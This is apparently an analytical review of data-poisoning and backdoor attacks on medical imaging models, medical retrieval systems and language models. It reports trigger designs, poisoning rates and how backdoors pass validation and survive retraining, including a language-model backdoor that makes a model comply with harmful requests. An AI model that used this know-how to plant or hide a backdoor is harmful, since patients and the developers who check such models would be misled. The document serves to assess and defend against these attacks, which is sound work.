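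Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, write the training penalty of a backdoored model as a sum over two groups of images. In slightly simplified form it is

Σ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) over the clean images + Σ *L*(*f*(*B*(*x*)), *t*) over the poisoned ones,

where *f* is the model, *y* the correct label, *B* the operation that adds the trigger and *t* the attacker's label. Training lowers the sum, so it pushes the model to be right about clean images and wrong about images with the trigger.

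A made-up example shows how strongly a few poisoned images can influence training. Of 1,000 training images, 50 show diseased lungs with the trigger and the false label "healthy". If a model gives the correct diagnosis a score of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1 on every image, its penalty is about 0.105 on each of the 950 clean images, or 100 in total. Its penalty on each poisoned image is 2.3, or 115 in total, so 5% of the images account for more than half of the overall penalty.

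The model can't remove those 115 points by getting worse at reading lungs, because that would add a larger penalty on the clean images. But it can learn a rule that applies only when the trigger is present. No clean image contains the trigger, so the rule adds no penalty there, and if it lowers the scores of the poisoned images to 0.1, the total penalty falls from 215 to 105. Zhao and colleagues likewise point out that deep networks have enough capacity to learn a few odd patterns without getting noticeably worse at the main task.

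### When every label is correct

Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct, so a developer can't detect it by asking a second radiologist to check them. The attacker might add a faint trigger only to X-rays of healthy people. The model may then learn to associate the trigger with health and classify a diseased lung as healthy when the trigger appears on it.

With correct labels, though, training pushes the model much less strongly to learn the trigger. In the example above, the model already scores healthy lungs at 0.1, for a loss of only 0.105 per image, so learning the trigger can reduce the loss by at most that much. With a false label, it could reduce the loss by up to 2.3 per image, about 22 times as much. This fits NIST's observation that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned images.

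Some clean-label attacks use no trigger. In feature collision, the attacker alters a training image so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the model's internal representation of it becomes close to that of a target image. For example, an attacker could alter a healthy X-ray so that its representation is close to that of a certain patient's diseased X-ray. Training on the altered image, which is correctly labeled "healthy", can cause the model to classify the patient's X-ray as healthy too.

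NIST considers clean-label attacks more realistic because, in many systems, the person who supplies the data doesn't label it. Its example is malware, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus software assigns the label. Hospital data is often similar, because the labels come from radiologists' reports.

### Why a backdoored model passes validation

Ordinary test images contain no trigger, so they never activate the backdoor, and sensitivity and AUC come out much as they would for an unpoisoned model. Tests on images from a second hospital miss the backdoor for the same reason, as do trials in which doctors use the product on ordinary patients. Testers also can't simply try every possible trigger. A black-and-white square of only 10 by 10 pixels allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰, although patterns close to the real trigger may also work.

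Images with triggers can easily end up in the test set when the training and test images come from one pool. This does not make the developer safer, because the poisoned test images carry the attacker's false labels. A backdoored model predicts those same labels, so the test counts its errors as correct answers.

Suppose 5% of the test images are poisoned and two models each classify 90% of clean images correctly. The honest model also reads 90% of the poisoned images correctly, which means that it matches their false labels only 10% of the time. The backdoored model matches them 98% of the time. The measured accuracies are

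honest model: 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10% = 86.0%

backdoored model: 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 98% = 90.4%.

A developer who picked the model with the better score would pick the backdoored one. Test images reveal the backdoor only if they contain the trigger and have the correct label, and the developer would need to know the trigger to make them.

### Experiments on medical images

The medical imaging attacks in this section all took place in laboratories. NIST lists real poisoning incidents, but none is medical. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to misbehave in under 24 hours. Around the same time, spammers tried to retrain Gmail's filter with millions of emails. On VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files, someone submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family, which led to that family being misclassified. All three systems kept learning from whatever people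 sent them. NIST adds that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training.

*FIBA* (2021) described an early attack designed for medical images. Any image can be broken down into waves of different widths, each with an amplitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). The attack's trigger is a change in the amplitudes rather than a visible object. This alters things like contrast, but the attack leaves the phases alone, which preserves the shapes in the image. This lets it work on models that classify every pixel, such as those that outline a tumour, as well as on models that give one answer per image. *FIBA* tested the attack on three medical tasks and reported that it beat earlier attacks and resisted various defences.

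Most recent work concerns foundation models, which developers train on a very large collection of data and then adapt to many tasks. The models in these experiments combine images and text. One part turns an X-ray into a list of numbers, another does the same for phrases such as "a chest X-ray of pneumonia", and the model picks the phrase whose numbers are closest to the image's. A developer can adapt such a model without changing its weights by training only a prompt, a short string of numbers placed before each class name. This method, called prompt learning, needs only a few dozen images per class.

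Hanif and colleagues showed that even this small adjustment leaves room for a backdoor. They trained a prompt and a trigger together so that each suited the other. The trigger was a small patch in a corner of the image and very faint noise over the whole image. On Kather, a collection of colon tissue images in nine classes, they poisoned 8 of 288 training images, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. They give the poisoned share as 5%, but 8 of 288 is 2.8%.

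Some members of the same group repeated and extended this work two years later in *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026). They used four foundation models and six datasets, again with a stated poisoning rate of 5%. The table shows some of their results.

| Model and images | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, backdoored prompt, no trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID-19 chest X-rays | 82.2% | 81.3% | 99.6% |
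| MedCLIP, MIMIC chest X-rays | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID-19 chest X-rays | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| PLIP, Kather tissue images | 90.8% | 87.8% | 98.2% |
| QuiltNet, DigestPath tissue images | 90.6% | 90.3% | 82.0% |

In most rows, the backdoor changes ordinary accuracy too little for anyone to notice. Differences of about a point mean little because Khan and colleagues took the clean results from the 2024 paper but ran the attack in their own set-up. MedCLIP on the MIMIC X-rays is an exception. Its accuracy fell by more than 11 points, and a developer who knew the model's normal accuracy would have reason to investigate.

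A hospital may also pass a compromised prompt on to others. When Khan and colleagues moved a prompt and its trigger unchanged from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, the attack's success rate fell by less than a tenth. It fell considerably more when they moved them from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP. Their proposed repair for infected prompts lowers the success rate to 5.1% in the best case but only to 66.6% in the worst. They have not yet tested the repair against an attacker who prepares for it.

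### What the experiments leave open

The success rates near 100% come from an attacker with unusual powers. In Hanif and colleagues' scenario, a hospital sends a few images to a dishonest service company, which trains the prompt. The hospital's own data could be clean. NIST would probably class this as model poisoning, in which the adversary directly controls the model's parameters. A dishonest hospital that sends harmful updates to the coordinator in federated learning is also carrying out model poisoning. NIST reports that most backdoors planted through such updates fade unless the dishonest participants regularly take part in training.

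Someone who only adds images to a public collection can't train the prompt to fit the trigger. The results for the older BadNets attack are more informative here, because it needs only images with a fixed patch and a false label, and it can work even when whoever trains the model is honest. Hanif and colleagues ran BadNets with prompt learning for comparison. On BioMedCLIP, it succeeded on 97.5% of the COVID-19 X-rays and all of the MIMIC X-rays. On MedCLIP, the rates were 51.0% and 28.4%. A developer has no obvious way to know in advance how well the attack would work on a given model.

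Even the lower rates may overstate how well the attack works, because a weak classifier puts many images in the wrong class without any trigger. In a two-class task, a model with 60% accuracy misclassifies about 40% of images, so an attack success rate of 40% would not show that the trigger had any effect. This problem affects comparisons between the weaker attacks, but not the rates above 95%.

None of these attacks used a trigger that came out of a scanner. The patch can look like the logos or symbols that appear on many medical images, but the researchers added it to the files with software. No X-ray machine would produce the faint noise by itself. In a hospital, the attacker would therefore have to alter the file between the scanner and the model. Outside medicine, researchers have used physical objects as triggers, including sunglasses and earrings for face recognition. A radiological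 equivalent might be a piece of metal on the patient's skin, but these medical studies don't include one.

Ordinary image processing weakens the trigger but doesn't reliably remove it. Khan and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the test images. On COVID-19 X-rays, this cut the attack's success rate from 99.6% to 55.1% for MedCLIP, but only from 100% to 88.4% for BioMedCLIP. Accuracy on clean images also fell, by more than ten points for BioMedCLIP.

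It is also unclear whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The transfer tests used the infected prompt unchanged, but a second hospital might continue training it on its own clean images. For other kinds of models, NIST describes latent backdoors, which attackers design to survive when a developer retrains the last few layers on clean data. Prompts work differently enough that this result may not apply to them.

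Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) tested a less artificial trigger on health records. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* describes their attack on models that predict whether intensive care patients will die in hospital. Staff in intensive care can't record everything, and on average 57% of the values in such records are missing. The team used a particular pattern of missing values as the trigger and made it resemble the gaps in real records. With 0.4% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against the simplest of four models. An earlier attack, which altered the measurements themselves, needed 3% of the data to be poisoned for the same result.

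Performance on ordinary patients barely changed. The stroke table on Kaggle looked suspicious because it had almost no missing values, but in this case even realistic-looking missing values concealed an attack. It's unclear from the study whether noise, blur or another common flaw could work equally well as a trigger in an X-ray.

### Poisoning a library that the model consults

Some newer systems use a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. When a doctor submits an X-ray with a question, software searches a library of past images and their reports for the most similar cases. A language model that can also process images then uses the new X-ray and the retrieved reports to write an answer. Someone who adds false reports to the library can cause the system to give wrong answers without changing its training data or weights.

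Researchers call this knowledge poisoning. It is closer to evasion, because the retrieved report is part of the trained model's input, although the doctor didn't supply it. NIST's definition of data poisoning for predictive models doesn't cover it, because that definition ties poisoning to the training stage. Whoever runs the library can delete the false entry, which keeps it out of the next answer, whereas a developer with a poisoned training set generally has to repair or retrain the model. But a false entry can do damage the day it arrives, and a validation study from the month before doesn't protect against it.

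Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, assumed an attacker who doesn't know what doctors will ask. Chest X-rays closely resemble one another, so a few false entries can hardly stand out in a search, but the similarity also means that the images in a library fall into groups. The attack uses one poisoned image per group, slightly altered so that the search software finds it similar to many others. The attached report changes details on which doctors could disagree, such as how severe a finding is, because a capable language model tends to correct crude errors.

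Fewer than 1% of the library's entries were poisoned. On true-or-false questions about IU-XRay, a public set of chest X-rays with reports, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 67.4% correctly without a library and 89.6% with a clean one. With a poisoned library and one of the search tools, it answered 77.9% correctly, so the attack removed about half of the library's benefit.

The attack barely changed accuracy on MIMIC X-rays, which was 37.8% before and 36.8% after. These scores are hard to interpret. Guessing would give about 50% if true and false answers were equally common, so something other than the attack was already going badly wrong. Yang and colleagues also ran a simpler attack for comparison, which appeared to raise accuracy to 41.0%. The clean result is an average over several search tools, while the poisoned one comes from a single tool, so differences of a few points are weak evidence of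 an attack's effect.

*How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested much heavier poisoning on LLaVA-Med, a smaller medical model. It measured the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positive cases that the model finds.

| Library for LLaVA-Med | F1 on IU-XRay | F1 on MIMIC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 88.4% |
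| Clean | 79.0% | 91.5% |
| 15% poisoned, images and text | 59.3% | 81.0% |
| 35% poisoned, images and text | 51.4% | 74.9% |

On IU-XRay, poisoning 15% of the library removed nearly all of its benefit, and poisoning 35% made the model perform worse than it did with no library. On MIMIC, where the clean library had added only three points, both levels of poisoning made the model perform worse than with no library. Zuo and colleagues conclude that even a single false entry can steer a system's answers, but their results tables cover only libraries with 15% or 35% of entries poisoned. Replacing a third of a hospital's reference cases unnoticed would be much harder than adding one false case.

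Both attacks lowered scores on ordinary questions without needing a trigger in the doctor's X-ray, as a backdoor would. A hospital that reran a fixed set of questions with known answers whenever the library changed would have a fair chance of noticing a drop from 79% to 59%. Such a test could easily miss a single false report that affects only a rare condition.

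## How feasible is a poisoning attack through a hospital's data?

Experiments on poisoned medical images usually assume that the attacker already controls the training data, or even the training itself. In a January 2026 article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Abtahi and colleagues consider how someone with an ordinary hospital job might get that control. They begin with an imagined case in which an insider slips about 250 poisoned images into a training set of a million. The resulting radiology AI, used across a hospital network, starts to miss early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. Nobody finds out for years because the errors look like familiar inequalities in care.

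This case rests on five premises: many people can add data to a training set; a few hundred poisoned samples are enough, however large the dataset; ordinary checks miss those samples; the planted behaviour survives any later training and its trigger occurs in real patients; and somebody has a reason to carry out the attack. If any premise is false for a given hospital and model, the attack fails.

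Abtahi and colleagues drew on 41 security studies to construct eight attack scenarios. They ran no attacks themselves, and they describe the scenarios as threat modelling, not documented incidents. They rate their confidence in five scenarios as medium, meaning that studies in related fields support them, and in the other three as low. A high rating would have required direct evidence relevant to health care. Three of the eight scenarios involve medical images.

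| Target | What the attacker contributes | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector retrained on a hospital's archive | 250 to 300 images among a million | 6 to 12 months | Medium |
| Pathology model built by federated learning | Harmful updates from one of 20 to 50 institutions | Over a year | Medium |
| Foundation model sold by a vendor | 1,000 to 2,000 training samples | Over a year | Medium |

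The others concern medication advice, operating room schedules, fake patient visits, organ allocation and triage in a crisis.

### Who can get data into a training set

The attacker in most of these scenarios can add or change data in the course of normal work, but can't touch the model's code or the computers that train it. Abtahi and colleagues count technicians, analysts, research coordinators, pathology staff and the people who document care in health records among the possible attackers. Few of these jobs require any expertise in AI.

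An attacker could plausibly have access to a hospital's images, since a hospital can't run without giving that access to staff such as technicians. But this doesn't give the attacker access to a developer's training set. Suppose a developer takes one in ten of a hospital's chest X-rays, and a technician who alters images can't tell which ones the developer will choose. The technician would have to alter about 2,500 images for 250 of them to reach the developer. Each altered image would also be in a patient's record, where a doctor may look at it.

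The technician usually doesn't control the labels either, which leaves only clean-label poisoning, and that requires more images. A research coordinator who prepares the export is in a much stronger position because they can see both which images are selected and how they are labeled. Fewer people could therefore carry out the attack than handle images, though the number may still be uncomfortably large in a project that pools data from fifty hospitals.

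An outsider might get in through an archive that a hospital has left open to the internet. *Millions of Patient Records at Risk* (2023), by the German security firm Aplite, reported more than 3,800 such DICOM servers in over 110 countries, exposing personal details of some 16 million patients. The number today may be quite different. The count is also a better measure of privacy risk than of poisoning risk, because a server that lets strangers read images doesn't necessarily let them replace any. Even if an outsider does replace an image, the attack works only if a developer then selects that image for training.

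In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network that someone with write access to CT scans could use to add or remove lung cancers, blending the change into the surrounding tissue. With a hospital's permission, they also hid a small device on its network and intercepted scans on their way from the scanner, which was possible because the hospital didn't encrypt this traffic.

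Three radiologists then read a mixture of altered and genuine scans. Before they knew about the manipulation, they diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour and found no cancer in 94% of those with a tumour removed. In a second, smaller round, they knew that some scans were altered but still misdiagnosed 60% of those with an added tumour and 87% of those with a tumour removed.

Three readers are too few to say how often radiologists in general would be fooled. The experiment also targeted individual patients' diagnoses, and nobody trained a model on the altered scans. It is relevant to poisoning mainly because altering a scan can corrupt its label, even if the attacker has no access to the label. If someone removes a tumour from a scan before a radiologist reads it, the report will say that the lungs are clear, and software that extracts labels from reports will record a healthy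 patient.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Abtahi and colleagues write that attacks on health care AI need only 100 to 500 poisoned samples, however large the training set is. If they are right, pooling millions of images does not make a hospital consortium safer from poisoning, and each new member gives attackers another place to insert poisoned data.

The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of samples comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models received more text, at roughly 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of model size from that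 of dataset size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times.

Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The team tested this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and the team counted an increase of more than 50 as a noticeable breakdown.

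The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which has 13 billion parameters. The largest model was no better protected, even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

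Souly and colleagues found much the same with other behaviours. They planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and another that made it comply with harmful requests. In these cases they poisoned a later stage of training, called fine-tuning, and varied the number of training samples from 1,000 to 100,000. For one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they fitted the formula

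attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*),

where *n* is the total number of samples and *k* the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, an attacker who wants a success rate of 80% needs about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The required number does rise, but so slowly that it hardly matters. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so it would be unwise to extend this one far beyond the sizes they tested.

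The number of poisoned samples an attack needs stays roughly the same as clean data is added only if the model, the behaviour being taught and the training settings don't change. In one experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, the number needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90 when the team lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. This work therefore doesn't establish 250 samples as a universal threshold.

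Medical language models are also vulnerable to small amounts of bad text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. In one experiment, this was about 2,000 false articles in a training set of 100 billion tokens. The resulting models made more harmful statements, without any trigger, but did as well as clean models on the standard medical benchmarks. For a training set 20 times as large, the team estimated that an attacker would need 40,000 articles. This estimate assumes that the number grows in proportion to the data, and the study didn't test whether a fixed number would be enough. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker may need fewer articles, but they studied triggered backdoors. False beliefs that surface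 in answer to ordinary questions could behave differently, because true statements about a topic such as vaccines compete with false ones, while nothing in ordinary text competes with a made-up trigger phrase.

### Do the cited image studies show the same?

Abtahi and colleagues write that a fixed number of poisoned images is also enough to attack a convolutional network, the standard type of image classifier. They put the number at about 200 to 400, whether the network trains on 10,000 images or a million, and cite the 2019 journal version of BadNets, the earliest of the backdoor attacks on image classifiers described above.

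The 2017 version of *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, reports experiments on handwritten digits and traffic signs, but none on medical images. The experiments varied the share of poisoned digits, and the paper highlights that the attack succeeded even at 10%. The standard digit collection has 60,000 training images, so 10% is around 6,000 poisoned images, well above 500. Fewer might also have been enough. But no experiment kept the number of poisoned images fixed while the training set grew, so the paper can't support a claim about 10,000 versus a million images.

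Other references fit the claims even less well. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures*, a 2025 preprint by Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, states that earlier work had poisoned medical imaging models with small samples. It cites BadNets and *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, a 2022 study by Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, but the 2022 study is about whether models can tell a patient's race from a scan, not about poisoning. The preprint's table of success rates also cites a 2018 paper for vision transformers, a type of image model that researchers introduced in 2020. The preprint also lists a few supplementary references for the image rows, so the ranges don't rest on these works alone.

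They cite their most informative reference for a related point, that percentages are a poor measure of an attacker's budget. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) compared several attacks on classifiers of ordinary photographs and found that two attacks with the same percentage of poisoned images may not be comparable if the datasets differ in size. This is a good reason to report absolute numbers, but it doesn't follow that only the absolute number matters.

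One experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues comes close to testing whether a fixed number of poisoned images is enough for an attack, regardless of the dataset's size. They kept the poisoned share at 1% and made the whole dataset larger, so the number of poisoned images grew too. If success depended only on that number, the larger datasets should have been easier to attack, at least until success levelled off. They saw no consistent trend across the attacks, which is weak evidence against a fixed number for images.

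They also tested how well a few hundred poisoned images work when a developer trains a classifier from scratch with common methods. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, and TinyImageNet has 100,000. The first four attacks in the table are meant to make the model misclassify one particular image, and the last two plant a backdoor.

| Attack | Success on CIFAR-10, 500 poisoned images | Success on TinyImageNet, 250 poisoned images |
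|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 2.3% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | 26% | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 1.0% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 2.7% | 0% |

Abtahi and colleagues give success rates of 70% to 95% for 100 to 500 poisoned images, and say the experiments behind them mostly used variants of CIFAR and ImageNet. Both backdoors in the table have much lower success rates. The comparison is a little unfair, because Schwarzschild and colleagues tested only attacks that leave the labels correct and allowed only tiny changes to each pixel. An insider who can also falsify labels would probably do better. Under conditions close to those of its original paper, the clean-label backdoor succeeded 86% of the time with 500 poisoned images, so high rates are possible in a favourable setting.

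The table also casts doubt on Abtahi and colleagues' explanation for the fixed number. They reason that a model making three to five passes through its data trains on 250 poisoned samples 750 to 1,250 times in all, and that this is enough to plant a backdoor however much clean data there is. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the models made 200 passes and so trained on poisoned images 100,000 times, yet both backdoors almost always failed. Planting a backdoor therefore depends not only on repetition but also on how strongly each poisoned image pushes the model towards the trigger.

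A study that Abtahi and colleagues cite elsewhere gives better support for the claim that a small number of poisoned images can be enough. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis needed only 300 poisoned images to plant a backdoor in a model trained on 3 million captioned images. Medical foundation models such as MedCLIP learn from images and text in a similar way. So a few hundred images can be enough in a very large dataset, at least for this kind of model and with a visible patch as the trigger. To show that the number needed stays the same as the dataset grows, researchers would have to plant the same 250 images among 10,000, 100,000 and a million X-rays, train several models on each set, and count how often the backdoor works. None of the image studies discussed here did this.

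### When clean images dilute the poison

Whether a larger dataset protects a model may depend on the trigger. Clean images don't contain an artificial trigger, such as an odd patch in the corner, so adding a million more wouldn't directly contradict what the model learns from the poisoned ones. This is a plausible reason why the number of poisoned examples needed would stay nearly constant as the dataset grows, and it matches the language experiments, in which the trigger was a phrase that ordinary text doesn't contain.

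The imagined radiology AI is different because it misses cancers in certain demographic groups. The patients' own characteristics serve as the trigger, and clean images of such patients are plentiful. Suppose 1% of the images in a training set show an early lung cancer, and a tenth of these come from the targeted group. The attacker adds 250 images of early cancers from this group, labelled "healthy". If the model can't otherwise tell the poisoned images from the clean ones, its best score for a cancer in this group is again the share of the group's cancer images that are labelled correctly.

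| Training images | Correctly labelled cancers in the group | Poisoned images | Best score for a cancer in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 250 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 250 | 0.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 0.80 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the attack works on the two smaller datasets but fails on the largest. The attacker would need more than 1,000 poisoned images to bring the score below 0.5 there, and ten times as many for a dataset of 10 million. In this example, success depends on the share of images that are poisoned, so pooling more data does protect patients.

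Real models score some cancers lower than others. A drop in the average score from nearly 1 to 0.8 could push some faint tumours below the threshold, so 250 images might still do some harm in the largest dataset. But this is much less harmful than a model that reliably overlooks cancer in one group, and Abtahi and colleagues offer no experiment in which a few hundred images among a million had that effect.

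An attacker could look for a natural feature that is rare in the clean data, such as an unusual implant, so that there are few correct examples to counteract the poisoned ones. But few patients would have the feature, so the attack could harm only those few, and the attacker would have to find or fabricate several hundred images that show it.

### Would anyone notice?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that hospitals check their data for technical faults and labelling mistakes but not for deliberate manipulation. In their example, one of 50 hospitals contributes 20,000 images, 250 of them poisoned. The poisoned images make up 0.025% of the pooled million, a share the researchers call invisible to statistical methods. But they make up 1.25% of that hospital's images, so a developer who examines each source separately has a better chance of finding them than one who examines only the pooled set.

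There is good evidence that testing a finished model on clean images misses a backdoor. Gu and colleagues found that adding a backdoor to a model that classifies handwritten digits raised its error rate on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, and some versions of the attack lowered it.

Poisoned images are less certain to pass inspection before training. Abtahi and colleagues state that such images pass all standard quality checks, but they did not put any through a hospital's checks. Schwarzschild and colleagues examined photographs altered by supposedly inconspicuous attacks and found some of the changes easy to spot. One attack had made a picture of a cat unrecognisable. When they limited how much each pixel could change, every attack became less effective. An attacker therefore has to choose between images that work well and images that look normal, and the highest published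 success rates may come from images that a radiographer would reject.

Few people look at training images one by one, though, and a radiologist who did might not recognise a faint pattern as manipulation. A developer who checks a random 1% of a million images would expect to see two or three of the 250 poisoned ones, and would still have to notice that something was wrong with them.

Nobody has measured how long a poisoned clinical model would stay in use. Abtahi and colleagues estimate 6 to 12 months, based on expert judgement, but elsewhere in the same article they mention 6 to 24 months, or three to five years for organ allocation. In a footnote to their preprint, they state more openly that the delays are modelled and that no direct measurement is available. Their summary of results nevertheless gives the 6 to 12 months in a sentence that begins with "empirical findings", so a hurried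 reader could easily mistake the estimate for an observed average.

In a real attack, the delay before detection would depend on how often the backdoor is triggered and whether anyone compares the model's answers with patients' later outcomes. Doctors may attribute each missed cancer to ordinary error if the trigger affects three patients a year, but somebody will probably complain within days if it affects every tenth scan.

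### From the trained model to the patient

A model trained on poisoned data is often trained further before it is used on patients. A vendor may adapt a foundation model to a new task, or a hospital may adjust a purchased model to its own scanners. Abtahi and colleagues expect a backdoor to persist through this further training, and cite work on backdoors that attackers designed to survive it.

Gu and colleagues planted an ordinary backdoor in a model for American traffic signs, then retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained model correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger stickers. For a model with no backdoor, the same stickers lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor therefore survived, but it was much weaker than in the original model, which had misclassified over 90% of stop signs with the trigger.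 The researchers could strengthen it by directly increasing some of the model's weights, but a hospital insider who only contributes images can't do that.

Later clean training also weakened backdoors in language models, though the size of the effect depended on the kind of training. When Souly and colleagues continued to train a model on ordinary text, it slowly became less likely to switch to German after the trigger. A short round of training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked far better. Training GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 German questions with English answers cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and similar training brought the rate almost to zero in another model. However, the researchers knew what the backdoor did when they designed this training, and a hospital that doesn't suspect a backdoor can't choose its examples so well. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an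 attack that lasts through realistic later training.

Some hospital models get no further training that could weaken the backdoor. The pneumonia detector in the first scenario is one example, because the attacker poisons the final model's own data. However, the detector is regularly retrained. New clean images might weaken the backdoor, but an insider who keeps the job could continue adding poisoned ones.

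The trigger then has to appear on a patient's scan. It can be a physical object. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and their backdoored model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. In a hospital, a person who can add a trigger to the image file could also alter the scan itself, as Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues did, without poisoning any training data. Adding a fixed mark is easier than convincingly erasing a tumour, but a backdoor requires the attacker to poison the training data and then add the trigger, perhaps years later.

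Demographic triggers avoid this difficulty because they are characteristics of the patients, so nobody has to tamper with a scan after the model is in use. But these are also the triggers that a large clean dataset dilutes. The imagined attack on a million images assumes both the small number of poisoned images that suits an artificial trigger and the ease of using a natural one, and it is doubtful that an attacker could have both.

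Attacks that target one particular image are even more fragile. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that feature collision succeeded 92% of the time under its original conditions, but only 7% of the time when they flipped the target image left to right. Two X-rays of the same patient are never identical, so an attacker who targets a future scan faces differences at least as large as that flip.

### Who would want to?

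Abtahi and colleagues list possible motives for poisoning a model: harming a particular group of patients, sabotaging an institution, damaging a competitor, and personal or financial gain. An insurer might want a model that rates patients as less urgent, and a drug company might want one that favours its products. They also suggest that a foreign state could plant backdoors in a vendor's foundation model and keep them for a future conflict.

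All of these motives are conceivable, but we can't tell from a list how many people hold them or why they would choose poisoning. An employee who wants to hurt a hospital can delete files or leak records and see the effect quickly. Poisoning takes months, may fail without the attacker knowing, and affects patients whom the attacker mostly can't choose. It suits somebody patient who values secrecy above certainty. An intelligence service fits that description better than an angry technician does, although the technician has routine access.

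In the fake-patient scenario, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people between $100 and $400 each, or $20,000 to $200,000 in total, to visit doctors over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms. The visits enter the health records and later the training data. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence in this scenario as low and say that it has no precedent. An obvious weakness, which they don't dwell on, is that several hundred paid strangers would have to keep quiet.

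One precedent cited for the vendor scenario is the attack on SolarWinds, an American software company. The attackers got into its build process and used its updates to reach thousands of organisations. The attack shows that capable groups will spend a long time corrupting a trusted supplier when the targets are valuable enough. But these attackers wanted access to computer networks, so the case doesn't show whether anyone would go to the same trouble to make a model misread X-rays.

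### No confirmed case

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone maliciously poisoning an imaging model in clinical use. Abtahi and colleagues report none, and the real poisoning incidents NIST lists all occurred outside medicine.

How reassuring the absence of known attacks is depends on how likely an attack would be to come to light. Suppose that attackers had poisoned ten clinical models, and that each had a 5% chance of being discovered and made public. The probability that we would have heard of none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With a hundred poisoned models, it falls to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. On these invented numbers, the absence of known attacks is good evidence against widespread poisoning but weak evidence against a handful of cases.

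The chance of discovery could well be lower than 5%. A hospital that notices a model missing cancers could attribute the errors to many innocent causes, including a new scanner or a change in its patients, and it may simply stop using the product. A vendor that finds poisoned data has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Investigators could also have trouble proving intent, even if they have the poisoned files.

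Laboratory work has shown that backdoors are possible and that tests on clean data miss them, and hospital staff have access to data. But nobody has publicly demonstrated a complete attack, in which an insider's altered images pass through a hospital's export and a developer's checks and lead to a wrong answer about a patient. The evidence Abtahi and colleagues present therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that poisoning will eventually occur in clinical AI. A hospital could safely test much of this attack path by planting harmless marked images in its own archive and counting how many reach a training set.

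## Models that learn the hospital instead of the disease

Pooling data from different hospitals can make a model unreliable even when every image is genuine and every label is correct. Suppose a developer combines 1,000 chest X-rays from hospital A, where 80% of the patients are sick, with 1,000 from hospital B, where 10% are. Radiographers at A place a metal "R" in the corner to mark the patient's right side, and those at B use a different marker. A model could learn to predict disease from the marker alone.

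| | Sick | Healthy | The model's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 800 | 200 | Always "sick" | 800 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 900 | Always "healthy" | 900 |

This model is right on 1,700 of 2,000 images, or 85%, and its AUC is also 0.85 if ties count as half. A test set drawn at random from the same pool has the same mix of patients, so the model would pass. If each hospital had 500 sick and 500 healthy patients, the model would be right on 1,000 of 2,000 images, no better than chance.

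A feature like this marker is called a shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. A model trained on images from only one of the hospitals could not learn this shortcut, because the marker is the same on all of them. The marker helps predict the label only when a developer pools images from hospitals with different shares of sick patients. The children's X-rays in the COVID-19 collections were an extreme case.

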